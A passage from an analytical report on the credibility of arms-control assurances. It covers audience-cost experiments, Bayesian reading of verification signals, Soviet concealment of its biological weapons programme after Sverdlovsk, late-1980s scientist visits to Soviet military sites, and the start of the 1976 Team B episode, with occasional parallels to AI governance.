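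Takei (2025) studied a different audience, the public of another country. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read about a future in which either China or Japan announces a massive military buildup. Half also read that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. All participants then rated from 1 to 4 how likely they were to believe that country's future commitments.

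For China, learning of the broken commitment lowered the average by 0.40 points, and the share of people likely to believe its future promises fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, the average fell by only 0.16 points, from 3.07 to 2.91, and the share fell by five percentage points, which could have been chance. Everyone assigned to a country read about the same buildup, so the difference comes from the broken promise rather than the weapons.

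*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) had already reported a similar result from a nationally representative sample of Americans, who considered a hypothetical dispute with China. They rated China's assurances about 0.30 points less credible on a five-point scale when told that it had broken its word in a different dispute. But the broken promise came with more aggressive past behaviour, so people may have been reacting to the aggression. Takei removed this problem by holding military behaviour constant.

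Patell and Guest cite Takei's experiment as evidence that audience costs can make assurances credible. The experiment supports only part of that claim, because Takei measured whether foreigners stop believing a country after it breaks a promise. He did not test whether the prospect of losing their trust makes the original promise more believable.

The penalty may also be too light to restrain anyone. Takei asked four further questions about both China and Japan, including whether respondents wanted to work with the country's government. Only three of the eight results showed a clear loss, and willingness to work with the government wasn't among them for either country. A leader who expects to lose trust but not cooperation risks little by making a promise.

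The studies of voters and of foreigners conflict less than they appear to, because voters were judging their own government's broken promises and foreigners were judging another country's. Takei's comparison of China with Japan suggests a possible reason for the different results. People tend to blame a rival's bad behaviour on its character and an ally's on its circumstances, and an ally's buildup may make them safer. If Americans are this lenient towards Japan, they would probably be at least as lenient towards their own government if it gained by breaking a promise to China. A broken promise to stay out of a war is different, because voters may have to fight in that war.

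For AI, the content of the promise therefore matters. If a president promises Beijing a cap on training runs and then lifts it, American voters who fear the technology might object, while those who mainly fear losing to China might approve. Citizens seem more likely to defend a promise by their government that protects them, such as one to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. But like the accident hotline, such a promise would reveal little about a government's attitude to wider restraint.

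A leader's public commitment is more credible when voters would punish the leader for breaking it, but only if the rival knows they would. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested this for threats with 1,404 Americans, who took the position of the country under threat. The participants recognised that a foreign leader who backed down would suffer politically at home. The foreign country's type of government made no detectable difference to how much political damage they expected or how credible they found the threat. Americans therefore might not dismiss a Chinese leader's public commitments merely because China is not a democracy, although the experiment did not cover promises of restraint. None of these surveys tested how Chinese officials read American commitments.

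### When good evidence fails to persuade

A sign's likelihood ratio depends on how senders behave, but its effect depends on how receivers think senders would behave. Suppose two officials in the same government watch a rival accept site visits, which had a ratio of 5 in the earlier example. The first starts 60% confident that the rival is sincere, and the second 10%. If both apply the ratio of 5, the first ends at 88% and the second at 36%, so even the suspicious official becomes much more confident that the rival is sincere.

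Now suppose the suspicious official decides, after the rival has agreed, that an insincere government would have accepted the visits 40% of the time instead of 10%. The ratio falls to 1.25, and this official's confidence rises only from 10% to 12%. The gap between the two officials has grown from 50 percentage points to 76, even though both watched the same inspections.

The suspicious official may have a good reason to change an estimate, such as discovering that the rival chose which buildings to show. Colleagues should worry if the only reason is that the rival accepted the visits. One way to guard against this is to write down the probabilities in Heuer's table before asking for the visits, and to revise them only for reasons that would have counted if the rival had refused.

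The experiments also suggest that some of the four signs will be harder to notice than others. Costly commitments may need to be large, since small costs had little effect in Quek's experiments unless the sender could recover them by keeping its word. Those senders kept their word by carrying out a threat, however, and a deposit that a government recovers by limiting its AI training might not persuade people in the same way. People could also overlook continuity through crises, because installment costs had a weak effect. Keeping a dialogue running for ten years takes money and political effort, but the sender spends them a little at a time, and no single contribution looks impressive.

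By contrast, a suspicious receiver may read too much into a mismatch between what a rival says at home and what it says abroad. Takei's respondents punished a rival's inconsistency much more than an ally's. An American official would be doing much the same by treating a belligerent speech in Beijing as proof of bad faith while excusing similar speeches in Washington as electioneering. Inspection gives the receiver more evidence, but people still have to decide what the findings mean. American officials faced that problem in 1979, after an outbreak of anthrax in a Soviet city.

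## The Soviet Union and the Biological Weapons Convention

When anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk in April 1979, the Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for four years. The Soviet Union had helped write it and was one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep a treaty's official records, but was violating it on an enormous scale. This is the clearest known case of a state using a treaty it had joined as cover. Defectors and former officials later revealed much of what had happened, so we can compare what outsiders could see at each stage with what was going on.

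### A treaty without inspection

President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would give up its offensive biological weapons. Britain, which no longer had a programme, proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. Moscow objected at first but changed its mind in 1971. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), American and Soviet negotiators then cut the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

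A few months before the signing, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme. In 1973 and 1974 the leadership set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian biotechnology organisation. In *Nuclear blindness*, Davis (1999) estimates that civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of its 52 sites, and that the system probably employed at least 50,000 people at its height.

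Outsiders could see only that the Soviet Union had signed the ban. Because the treaty had no inspections, a cheating government had as much reason to sign as an honest one, so the signature was weak evidence of honesty, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The lack of inspections was not much of a warning either, because the United States had also agreed to drop them while it was destroying its own stockpile.

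Davis writes that Western governments nonetheless closed intelligence desks, cut budgets, and transferred or retired the people who understood the subject. In 1979 a senior British official still called the threat from biological weapons nebulous. Davis blames the treaty, a preoccupation with nuclear weapons, and Nixon's announcement, which gave the impression that biological weapons had never worked well. By closing the desks, governments also gave up the means to make the systematic search that Heuer recommends before ruling out deception.

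### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

The first reports reached the West in October 1979, through a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepts from the spring, and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and of a visit by the Soviet defence minister (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*). The CIA thought at first that this was too little to establish a violation. By March 1980 the Defense Intelligence Agency believed the evidence pointed strongly to an illegal store of biological agents.

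The Soviet government replied that people had eaten infected meat, and it refused to let foreign investigators into Sverdlovsk. In April 1980 American diplomats were already speculating that the Soviet government might propose a World Health Organization investigation on terms that would keep foreign specialists out of the city.

The meat story was believable. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) notes that anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution. The authorities also told the story to their own citizens. Posters and newspapers in the city warned against uninspected meat, and Soviet medical and veterinary journals repeated the explanation in 1980. One local health official later said that insiders had understood the story to be "utter nonsense" (Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Soviet anthrax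 leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*). He and his colleagues had nevertheless spent months seizing and testing meat.

American experts disagreed about what had happened. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, to review the evidence. He was sceptical, partly because much of it came second-hand from Soviet doctors. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk that April also reported seeing nothing unusual. Other scientists noted that even a leak from a military laboratory might have come from defensive research, which the treaty allowed.

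The intelligence agencies were right about the source, but some of their evidence was wrong. In a memorandum from about 1980, the CIA argued that Moscow had relied almost entirely on soldiers to deal with the outbreak. Meselson and colleagues later found that soldiers had little or no part in the medical and public health response. The United States was also accusing Soviet allies of using toxins known as "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge investigators eventually found unsubstantiated. Scientists who doubted one accusation had some reason to doubt the other.

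In Jervis's terms the outbreak was an index, since no government would choose to send such a signal. But Moscow could influence how people interpreted it by removing records and offering a rival explanation. Its refusal to admit investigators was weak evidence of a violation, because Sverdlovsk was already closed to foreigners and a Soviet government with nothing to hide might well have kept them out too.

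### Reassurance from Soviet doctors

In 1986 Meselson again asked to take independent scientists to the city. Soviet officials instead invited him to meet four physicians who had dealt with the outbreak, and in 1988 two of them travelled to the United States to present their account. They described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 affecting the skin. All 64 deaths were among the intestinal cases, as would be expected if contaminated meat had caused the outbreak.

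The presentations convinced several American scientists who attended that the Soviet account was plausible, though they wanted more evidence. Meselson told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. CIA analysts were not persuaded and subtitled their May 1988 report "The Deception Continues". One claim they criticised was that more men than women had died partly because the head of a household always got the largest portion of meat.

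The data the Soviet government shared misled some well-qualified people. The government chose what to share, the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, and nobody could go to Sverdlovsk to check. A rival seeking cover loses very little by sharing data on those terms.

The doctors' honesty was also a poor guide to whether the official explanation was true. Olga Yampolskaya, one of the four physicians at the Moscow meeting, had treated victims in intensive care and later co-authored the study that disproved it. Sincere scientists can still pass on a false account if their government controls the records they rely on.

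Other developments made the late 1980s look encouraging. Moscow was letting foreign scientists monitor nuclear testing. In 1988 it also paused its decades-long campaign of false claims that the United States used biological weapons, and did not resume it until 1995, according to CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland. The Politburo had begun discussing the secret Soviet biological weapons programme in November 1986. Leitenberg reports that the plan was to destroy the stockpiles and keep the rest of the programme.

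### Pasechnik's defection and the 1991 visits

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The inspector David Kelly writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that Britain and the United States had already gathered an impressive amount of intelligence by the mid-1980s. But only Pasechnik's account was credible enough to get their leaders' attention.

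The two governments kept this quiet. President Bush did not raise the subject when he met Gorbachev at Malta that December, and the American and British ambassadors protested in private the following May. The British press did not name Pasechnik until The Spectator (1993) did so in January 1993. Russian newspapers began to question the Sverdlovsk story in 1990, but otherwise an analyst relying on public evidence knew little more than in 1988.

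Internal papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that Soviet officials argued about how much to admit. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that the outbreak was under investigation and exchanging some information. Moscow had consistently denied for a decade that it had ever had such weapons, and Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that an exchange would contradict those denials. The Foreign Ministry withdrew the wording the next day.

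American and British leaders and officials pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister about the Soviet biological weapons programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Leitenberg says the Politburo papers show beyond doubt that Gorbachev knew of the programme while denying that it existed. But the military was also lying to him, and a summary he received in May 1990 described the programme very selectively. Gorbachev had forced through large cuts in other weapons against military opposition, but his sincerity about those cuts was a poor guide to what he would say about biological weapons.

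Gorbachev invited the Americans and British to visit Biopreparat. Negotiating the length of each visit, the size of the team and the conditions of access gave the Soviets time to clean up and prepare cover stories. In January 1991 the visitors saw four institutes, chosen because Pasechnik knew them well. Their hosts kept them out of some laboratories by citing quarantine rules. At one institute, technical staff admitted to research on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. Hoffman writes that the visitors left more suspicious than before.

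In the earlier site-visit example, a rival's consent raised the receiver's confidence from 40% to 77% because we assumed that an insincere government would accept only one time in ten. That assumption would have been badly wrong here, since refusing after Pasechnik's defection would have looked like an admission of guilt. Suppose instead that a sincere government accepts with probability 0.9 and an insincere one with probability 0.6. Consent then raises confidence only to 50%. How the visit goes is much stronger evidence. If the obstruction that followed had a probability of 0.1 under a sincere government and 0.7 under an insincere one, confidence drops to 12.5%.

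Even the obstruction would have been harder to interpret without Pasechnik, because legitimate laboratories also have quarantine rules and much of the equipment had peaceful uses. Kelly explains that the inspectors had no honest Soviet declaration to check, so they had to judge what officials told them against intelligence.

### Yeltsin's admission and the trilateral visits

Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak. As Russian president, he told Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were correct, and in April he issued a decree promising to obey the convention. That June, Meselson and colleagues were finally able to begin work in the city.

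Without the hospital records, the investigators used a government list of 68 people who had died, along with gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews with families. They mapped the likely daytime locations of 66 patients, and 60 of these locations fell within a narrow strip running south from Compound 19. Livestock had died further along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April 1979, just before the first people fell ill. The study concluded that anthrax had escaped from the military site.

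This settled where the anthrax came from but not what it was for. Meselson estimated that no more than about a gram was released, so the anthrax could have been for defensive research. American weapons specialists thought that figure far too low. Even a careful scientific investigation, published fifteen years after the release, could not have proved a treaty violation without testimony from people inside the programme.

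In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's non-military biological sites at any time. Leitenberg says that Russia also promised access to its Ministry of Defence laboratories. According to a UK parliamentary answer, American and British officials visited four Russian sites under the agreement, in October 1993 and January 1994. Kelly reports that the first three showed evidence of activity after 1975 that did not fit civilian work, such as space for filling weapons. The visitors never got into the Ministry of Defence laboratories.

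Each side had a right to inspect the other, and Russia used it. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that it admitted Russian inspectors to two sites only after Vice-President Al Gore personally intervened. Kelly thinks the drug industry's reaction contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject a draft inspection protocol for the convention. Dando and Whitby (2025) still think the convention will probably need declarations, visits and inspections, among other measures, but see little prospect of getting them soon.

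Meanwhile, Russian negotiators asked for detailed rules, including a two-day limit on visits and narrow definitions of each site. Leitenberg says they caused the talks to fail while Yeltsin lost interest. Kelly also faults Russia for hiding its military programme, but attributes the final collapse to a lack of collective resolve. The talks ended with a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the Americans never answered. An outsider who knew only that the talks had stopped could not have told who was to blame.

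### Scoring the four signs

The table judges each sign by what outsiders could see at the time.

| Sign | 1975 | 1980 | 1988 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly commitment | Joined a ban without inspection: uninformative | No change: uninformative | None on biological weapons: uninformative | Admitted the violation but kept the programme's managers: mildly reassuring |
| Inspection or data sharing | None, with American agreement: uninformative | Kept investigators out of Sverdlovsk: weak warning | Shared selected data but allowed no visit: misleading | Agreed to visits, but military sites stayed closed: mixed |
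| Agreement between home and abroad | No visible contradiction: uninformative | Blamed meat in both places: misleading | Same story in both places: misleading | President and other officials disagreed: warning |
| Continuity through crises | Too early to judge | Stayed in the treaty as relations collapsed: misleading | Stayed in through years of accusations: misleading | Russia reaffirmed the treaty: mildly reassuring |

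Before 1992, the refusal of access was the only sign that correctly suggested cheating, and it was weak evidence. The consistency of Soviet statements was the most misleading sign, because a government that controls its newspapers can tell the same lie everywhere. Contradictions appeared only when that control weakened. By 1992, Yeltsin had said that the anthrax came from the military site, but the chairman of his own disarmament committee was publicly doubting it. This was a useful warning that the president's word might not bind the people running the laboratories.

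Continuity was misleading for a different reason. Leaving the treaty would have drawn attention to the programme, so a cheating government had a strong reason to stay in even when relations were at their worst. Continuity is a more useful sign when staying in requires a government to give something up, as the trilateral visits did.

The case against Moscow therefore depended heavily on a defector, and receivers cannot count on getting one. Suppose, for illustration, that a secret programme of this size had a 5% chance each year of losing a senior scientist to the West. The chance of no such defection in the fourteen years after 1975 would be 49%. A receiver who began with even odds that the programme existed, and had seen no defection by the autumn of 1989, should still have been 33% confident that it did. The absence of defectors from a closed state is therefore only modest reassurance,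 and it would be weaker still if the yearly chance of defection were below 5%.

### Did Soviet leaders think the United States was cheating?

Soviet leaders may have expected the United States to cheat and not wanted to be caught without biological weapons of their own. This motive differs from the pursuit of advantage described so far. Davis writes that the Soviet government could not believe the United States would be foolish enough to give up its biological weapons, and regarded the treaty as worthless.

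American agencies may have encouraged this belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to suggest that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-year. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether the deception had been too clever.

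Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas considered the deception's effects in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme, which draws on interviews, Central Committee papers and declassified Western documents, according to CISSM. They thought the false belief might have led to a massive expansion of anthrax work, according to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012). But Leitenberg concluded in 2014 that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. The two judgements are compatible if the deception led Moscow to expand one part of a programme it would have built anyway.

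Leitenberg's evidence is uneven. The Central Committee papers contain no mention of the American messages, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so they are a poor guide to a decision made in 1971. His interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists are probably stronger evidence. Soviet intelligence also seems never to have identified a possible US site for the supposed programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a more domestic motive. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and scientists who wanted support for genetic engineering pointed to its military uses.

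Much of Moscow's behaviour fits both readings. Even if it feared American cheating and would have liked to inspect American laboratories, it would still have preferred a treaty without inspectors because it had its own secret to protect. Its public accusations do not help distinguish between the readings either, since it was willing to invent them.

Later events suggest that fear was not the full explanation. In December 1991 a Soviet team visited four American sites, found derelict weapons-filling lines and dilapidated storage bunkers from before 1969, and claimed that the United States had kept a mothballed capability. A month later Soviet-era military officials advised Yeltsin to continue the programme. They may have distrusted what the team had seen, but a leadership that only feared falling behind should have found the visit at least somewhat reassuring.

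The Soviet violation is weak evidence about motive. If a state seeking advantage would cheat with probability 0.9 and a frightened one with probability 0.7, discovering the cheating favours the first explanation by only about 1.3 to 1. The motive hardly affects whether a receiver should rely on the treaty, because either kind of state would be breaking it and hiding the fact. It matters more for what the receiver does next, because a frightened cheater might stop if it could inspect the other side properly, whereas one seeking advantage would use the same visits to gather material for counter-accusations.

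The United States also sent a sincere signal that failed. It destroyed its biological weapons in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities, which was a real sacrifice if the weapons were useful. But Nixon's announcement had suggested that they were not, so a suspicious Soviet official could conclude either that Washington had given up nothing of value or that it was lying. Part of the American government had spent more than a year encouraging the belief that it was lying.

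## Foreign scientists at Soviet military sites, 1986 to 1989

While Soviet officials kept Meselson out of Sverdlovsk, they let other Americans put instruments near their main nuclear test site, photograph a disputed radar and hold a detector over a live warhead. These visits grew out of a pause in nuclear testing that Mikhail Gorbachev announced in 1985, a few months after becoming Soviet leader.

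The pause began on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and was due to end that December unless the United States joined. The United States never did, but Gorbachev extended the pause four times, according to *Soviets to resume N-testing* (The Press, 1987). The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, more than eighteen months after the pause began and a few weeks after an American test.

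In *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (Hughes 2026), the physicist says the Reagan administration called the moratorium propaganda and said nobody could verify it. American officials suggested that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests and didn't need more for a while, and that they might be cheating with small explosions in Kazakhstan. *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa 2019) adds that the administration wanted to keep developing new nuclear weapons, so it had its own reason to refuse.

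The point about timing was a good one in August 1985. A government gives up little by pausing after a burst of testing, so one seeking cover would announce a pause as readily as a sincere one. The point grew weaker each time the Soviets extended the pause, because their weapons designers went without tests while the Americans kept testing. Anyone with seismometers close enough to the site could check the separate charge of cheating.

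### Seismic stations near Semipalatinsk

Soviet leaders had long resisted on-site inspections. Talks on banning underground nuclear tests failed in 1962 because President Kennedy wanted at least five or six inspections a year and Khrushchev would accept no more than two or three. But in October 1985, Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, suggested inviting outsiders to monitor the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests.

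Cochran, who worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, had a similar idea. In January 1986 he drafted identical letters asking Reagan and Gorbachev to allow seismic stations around both countries' test sites. A Soviet diplomat insisted that the letters also call on Reagan to join the moratorium, and that demand ended the plan. It is a reason to take the propaganda charge seriously.

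Velikhov was more flexible, and in May 1986 he and the NRDC's chairman signed an agreement in Moscow to place three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan and three around the Nevada site. The Soviets promised to admit the Americans even if Washington turned Soviet scientists away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC San Diego Seismologists*.

Accounts differ on whether Soviet leaders formally approved the seismic stations. Velikhov told Spencer, in *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, that the defence ministry called the plan "high treason", that the Politburo wanted more study, and that Gorbachev never made a final decision but left him fairly free to go ahead. Cochran also remembers that full permission never came. Yet the Central Committee's *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986) formally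 approved the project on 9 July, the day the Americans began setting up the first station. The resolution accepted a memo co-written by the defence minister and ordered the party's propaganda department to promote the project through an interview in Pravda and a television report.

The project was partly propaganda, as the US government said. But a sincere government would also have publicized its openness, and the publicity did not make the recordings less reliable.

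The first recordings showed earthquakes and no nuclear tests. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) predicted that permanent instruments, in boreholes about 100 metres deep, would detect explosions as small as a few tons of TNT at the site. Until those were ready, the team used seismometers on the surface, where there is more background noise. Secret testing at Semipalatinsk would have been very risky from July 1986, but the stations were installed too late to check the first eleven months of the moratorium.

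The project also helped with an older dispute, the Reagan administration's accusation that Moscow had probably broken a 1974 treaty limiting tests to 150 kilotons. In 1987 and 1988 the scientists set off chemical explosions near the Semipalatinsk and Nevada test sites to compare how well the rock carried the shock. Velikhov said the hard rock at Semipalatinsk carried it much better than the ground in Nevada, which made Soviet tests look larger from abroad than they were. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that Soviet testing was consistent with the limit, as Cochran (1990) noted in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*.

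The Soviet military had insisted that the Americans switch off their instruments if testing resumed. To get to Kazakhstan, Cochran had to sign a memorandum agreeing that the research did not require recording weapons tests. In February 1987 Soviet officials ordered the team to shut down for at least three days. The stations could therefore help confirm that the Soviet Union wasn't testing, but they could not measure its tests once it started again.

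Moscow let the stations move to new sites from 1988 and agreed to more of them. In 1990 Cochran told the Senate that the network would operate during every Soviet test. If Moscow had wanted only a show, the end of the moratorium would have been a convenient time to send the Americans home. The expansion is probably better evidence of sincerity than the original invitation, because the Americans would now be recording Soviet tests.

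Moscow stood to gain from the project. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest American tests for a year, and the NRDC credited its stations with helping to persuade moderate members. Congressional negotiators dropped the measure before it became law. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, note that the measure would have applied only as long as the Soviet Union restricted its testing too. Moscow therefore could not have used it to restrain the Americans while testing freely.

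The US government was slow to offer the same access. In 1986 it refused to let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed Nevada sites unless they also watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred way of measuring explosions. The seismologists did not reach the Nevada stations until 1988, after Velikhov wrote to Reagan.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

CORRTEX uses a cable in a hole drilled beside the bomb. Scientists measure how fast the shock wave travels along the cable and use that speed to calculate the size of the explosion. In 1988 the two governments tried the method on a nuclear test in each country. The Soviet test took place at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The governments also told each other the yields of five earlier tests.

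This Joint Verification Experiment brought American government scientists much closer to a Soviet bomb than the NRDC's team had been, but it dealt with a narrower problem. CORRTEX can show whether an announced test stays below 150 kilotons but can't detect a secret one, so it was of little use for verifying a complete ban. Cochran told the Senate that seismic stations inside the Soviet Union could measure yields at least as accurately, to within about 15%, and at far lower cost. Velikhov called the experiment a waste of money, though he conceded that it may have built some trust.

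Cochran thought the Americans insisted on CORRTEX to hold off a test ban. As evidence he quoted Frank Gaffney, a Pentagon official under Reagan, who argued in a 1988 article that the more time the two sides wasted on such techniques, "the easier it will be to stave off" demands for a ban. Gaffney spoke for only part of the American government, and Cochran was campaigning for a ban. But a Soviet official who read the article would have had good reason to think Washington was using verification as cover.

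### A warhead in the Black Sea

By 1988 the two governments were also arguing about nuclear cruise missiles on ships. The Soviet government wanted to limit them because American ones could reach Soviet cities from nearby waters. American negotiators replied that inspectors could not tell nuclear missiles from conventional ones without intruding too far. Cochran and Velikhov decided to test what radiation detectors could do.

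On 5 July 1989, American scientists boarded the Soviet cruiser *Slava* off Yalta and placed a detector about 70 centimetres from the warhead of a cruise missile. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Cochran, 2011) reports that Yuli Khariton, who ran one of the Soviet weapons laboratories, had objected strenuously and that Gorbachev had overruled him. A KGB officer stood over the Americans to enforce a ten-minute limit. By adding periods for setup and calibration, they collected about 24 minutes of data.

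The detector confirmed that the warhead contained plutonium and uranium. A Soviet helicopter picked up neutrons from it at about 70 metres. Neither method could reliably find a warhead behind shielding, so failing to detect one would not have proved that a ship carried no nuclear weapons.

Khariton's worry had some basis, because American weapons scientists later used the data to work out features of the design. Cochran thought this did no harm to Soviet security. Still, the Soviet government gave up some secrecy over a weapon in service, which makes this visit more persuasive evidence of good faith than a visit to an obsolete site. But a government seeking cover might have given up the same secrecy if it hoped to limit American cruise missiles.

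The physicist Steve Fetter, who helped take the measurements, says in *Steve Fetter Oral History* that Gorbachev's openness changed American views of whether Moscow would accept serious verification. It did not persuade General Colin Powell, the top American military officer. In December 1989 he rejected a proposal to store naval nuclear weapons ashore, partly because he saw no effective way to verify it. Less than two years later, both governments promised to take their short-range nuclear weapons off surface ships, and they did so without any joint verification. The Soviet Union was close to collapse by then, so it is hard to tell how much the visit contributed.

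### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences and required early-warning radars to be built along a country's border, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside the country could help direct missile defences. The Soviet Union nevertheless built a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia.

Soviet officials said that the radar tracked objects in space, which the treaty allowed. Velikhov repeated this in a 1986 interview (*War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Evgeny Velikhov, 1986*, American Archive of Public Broadcasting). But that December, Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, acknowledged in an internal note that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inwards (Katayev 1986).

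The American account was misleading too. The Pentagon described the radar as a battle-management system, built to direct a missile defence. But a secret CIA report of June 1986 had correctly concluded that the radar was meant to close a gap in early warning, as Hoffman (2010) recounts in *The Glasnost tours*. The Soviets had put it in the wrong place to save money and be near transport.

In the first half of 1987, the Senate voted 93 to 2 to call for dismantling the radar, and the House voted 416 to 0 that it violated the treaty, according to the Reagan Library (1987). In September, Velikhov took three House members, congressional staff, Cochran and some journalists to see the radar. The visitors took more than a thousand photographs, and nobody interfered.

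The visitors found that the building could not withstand a nearby nuclear explosion. They also measured the spacing between the receivers, which showed that the radar's wavelength was too long for battle management. The radar violated a treaty, but these findings were evidence that it was less dangerous than the Pentagon claimed.

The visit was much better evidence about the radar than about the Soviet government. Suppose a visitor began with even odds that the radar was for early warning or for battle management. If the measured spacing had a probability of 0.95 for an early-warning radar and 0.05 for a battle-management radar, the visitor would end up 95% confident that it was for early warning. Now suppose the visitor began 40% confident that the government was sincere, and that a sincere government would have invited the legislators with probability 0.5 and one seeking cover with probability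 0.3. The 0.3 is fairly high because everyone already knew about the radar and a tour might soften the charge. The invitation would then raise the visitor's confidence in the government's sincerity only to 53%.

American reactions were similarly cautious. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the State Department called the tour a small but welcome step and no substitute for effective verification. The newspaper's editorial, *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*, observed that the tour suited Moscow, which hoped to preserve the ABM Treaty to slow American research on missile defence.

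Moscow's next steps were mixed. In October 1987 Gorbachev told the American secretary of state, George Shultz, that construction of the radar would stop for a year. Shultz replied that only dismantling it would be enough. A month later, five senior officials who handled Soviet arms policy recommended pressing Washington for concessions in exchange for action on the radar. In December the Soviets let American inspectors photograph two other disputed radars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987).

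In 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, finally told the Soviet legislature that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated the treaty. He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman calls this explanation dubious, because Shevardnadze had signed the five officials' recommendation two years earlier.

Americans learned almost nothing new about the radar from the admission. A government seeking cover might make such an admission, because admitting what everyone knows can make its other denials more believable. In *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?*, Fisher (1989) responded by demanding that Moscow also admit to its long-running work on missile defence.

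But the admission hurt the Soviet government by discrediting years of its statements and proving right the Americans who had said that Moscow cheated on treaties. The government also began tearing the radar down, which was stronger evidence than the speech because it ended the violation. An admission would be stronger evidence if it revealed a violation that the other side had not already found.

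### Would a government seeking cover have let them in?

The Soviet leadership did not open every site that Velikhov suggested. The Pentagon claimed that lasers at Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan, could attack satellites, and published a drawing of one firing into the sky. In February 1987 Velikhov proposed inviting Americans to see the site. The Central Committee rejected the idea within a week, after its staff warned that the visitors would quickly notice how old the equipment was.

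Velikhov finally got a group into the site on 8 July 1989. They found lasers about as powerful as those Western companies sold for industrial use. The operators said they had never even detected a reflection from a satellite. The secrecy had hidden a weapon that didn't work, but an American who heard about the 1987 refusal might easily have thought it hid one that did. A government whose AI laboratories are further behind than it claims would have a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

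The visitors found no secret tests at Semipalatinsk, no battle-management radar at Krasnoyarsk and no working laser weapon at Sary Shagan. The truth at each site was less damaging to Moscow than what American officials alleged, so opening the sites helped the Soviet government whether or not it wanted wider restraint. A government seeking cover might well have opened them too. The opposition of Soviet generals and weapons designers suggests that Moscow gave something up by allowing access, but outsiders saw little of that opposition at the time.

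Velikhov organised access to the test site, the radar, the warhead and the lasers under the same policy, and the Soviets decided what to show, so the visits were not independent pieces of evidence. They would have been more informative if the scientists had had a right to choose sites or to arrive at short notice. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles gave inspectors a legal right of access, but only to the places it covered.

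Visits to some Soviet military sites revealed little about the sites that stayed closed, as the biological weapons programme shows. Biopreparat kept working throughout these years, and its activities were at least as bad as the Americans had alleged. In 1988, while American scientists were recording earthquakes in Kazakhstan, Soviet doctors were touring the United States with the false story that contaminated meat had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk.

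## How American intelligence read Soviet intentions, 1976 to 1989

By the time Gorbachev let foreign scientists into Soviet military sites, officials in Washington had been arguing for a decade about what the Soviet Union wanted. The argument sharpened in 1976, when the CIA let outside critics study its secret evidence and write a rival assessment.

### Team B

American intelligence agencies regularly produced a joint estimate of Soviet long-range nuclear forces. In 1976 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group from outside the agencies, proposed that independent experts examine the same data and reach their own conclusions. George H. W. Bush, then head of the CIA, agreed. Several outside panels took part, and the one that studied Soviet objectives became known as Team B.

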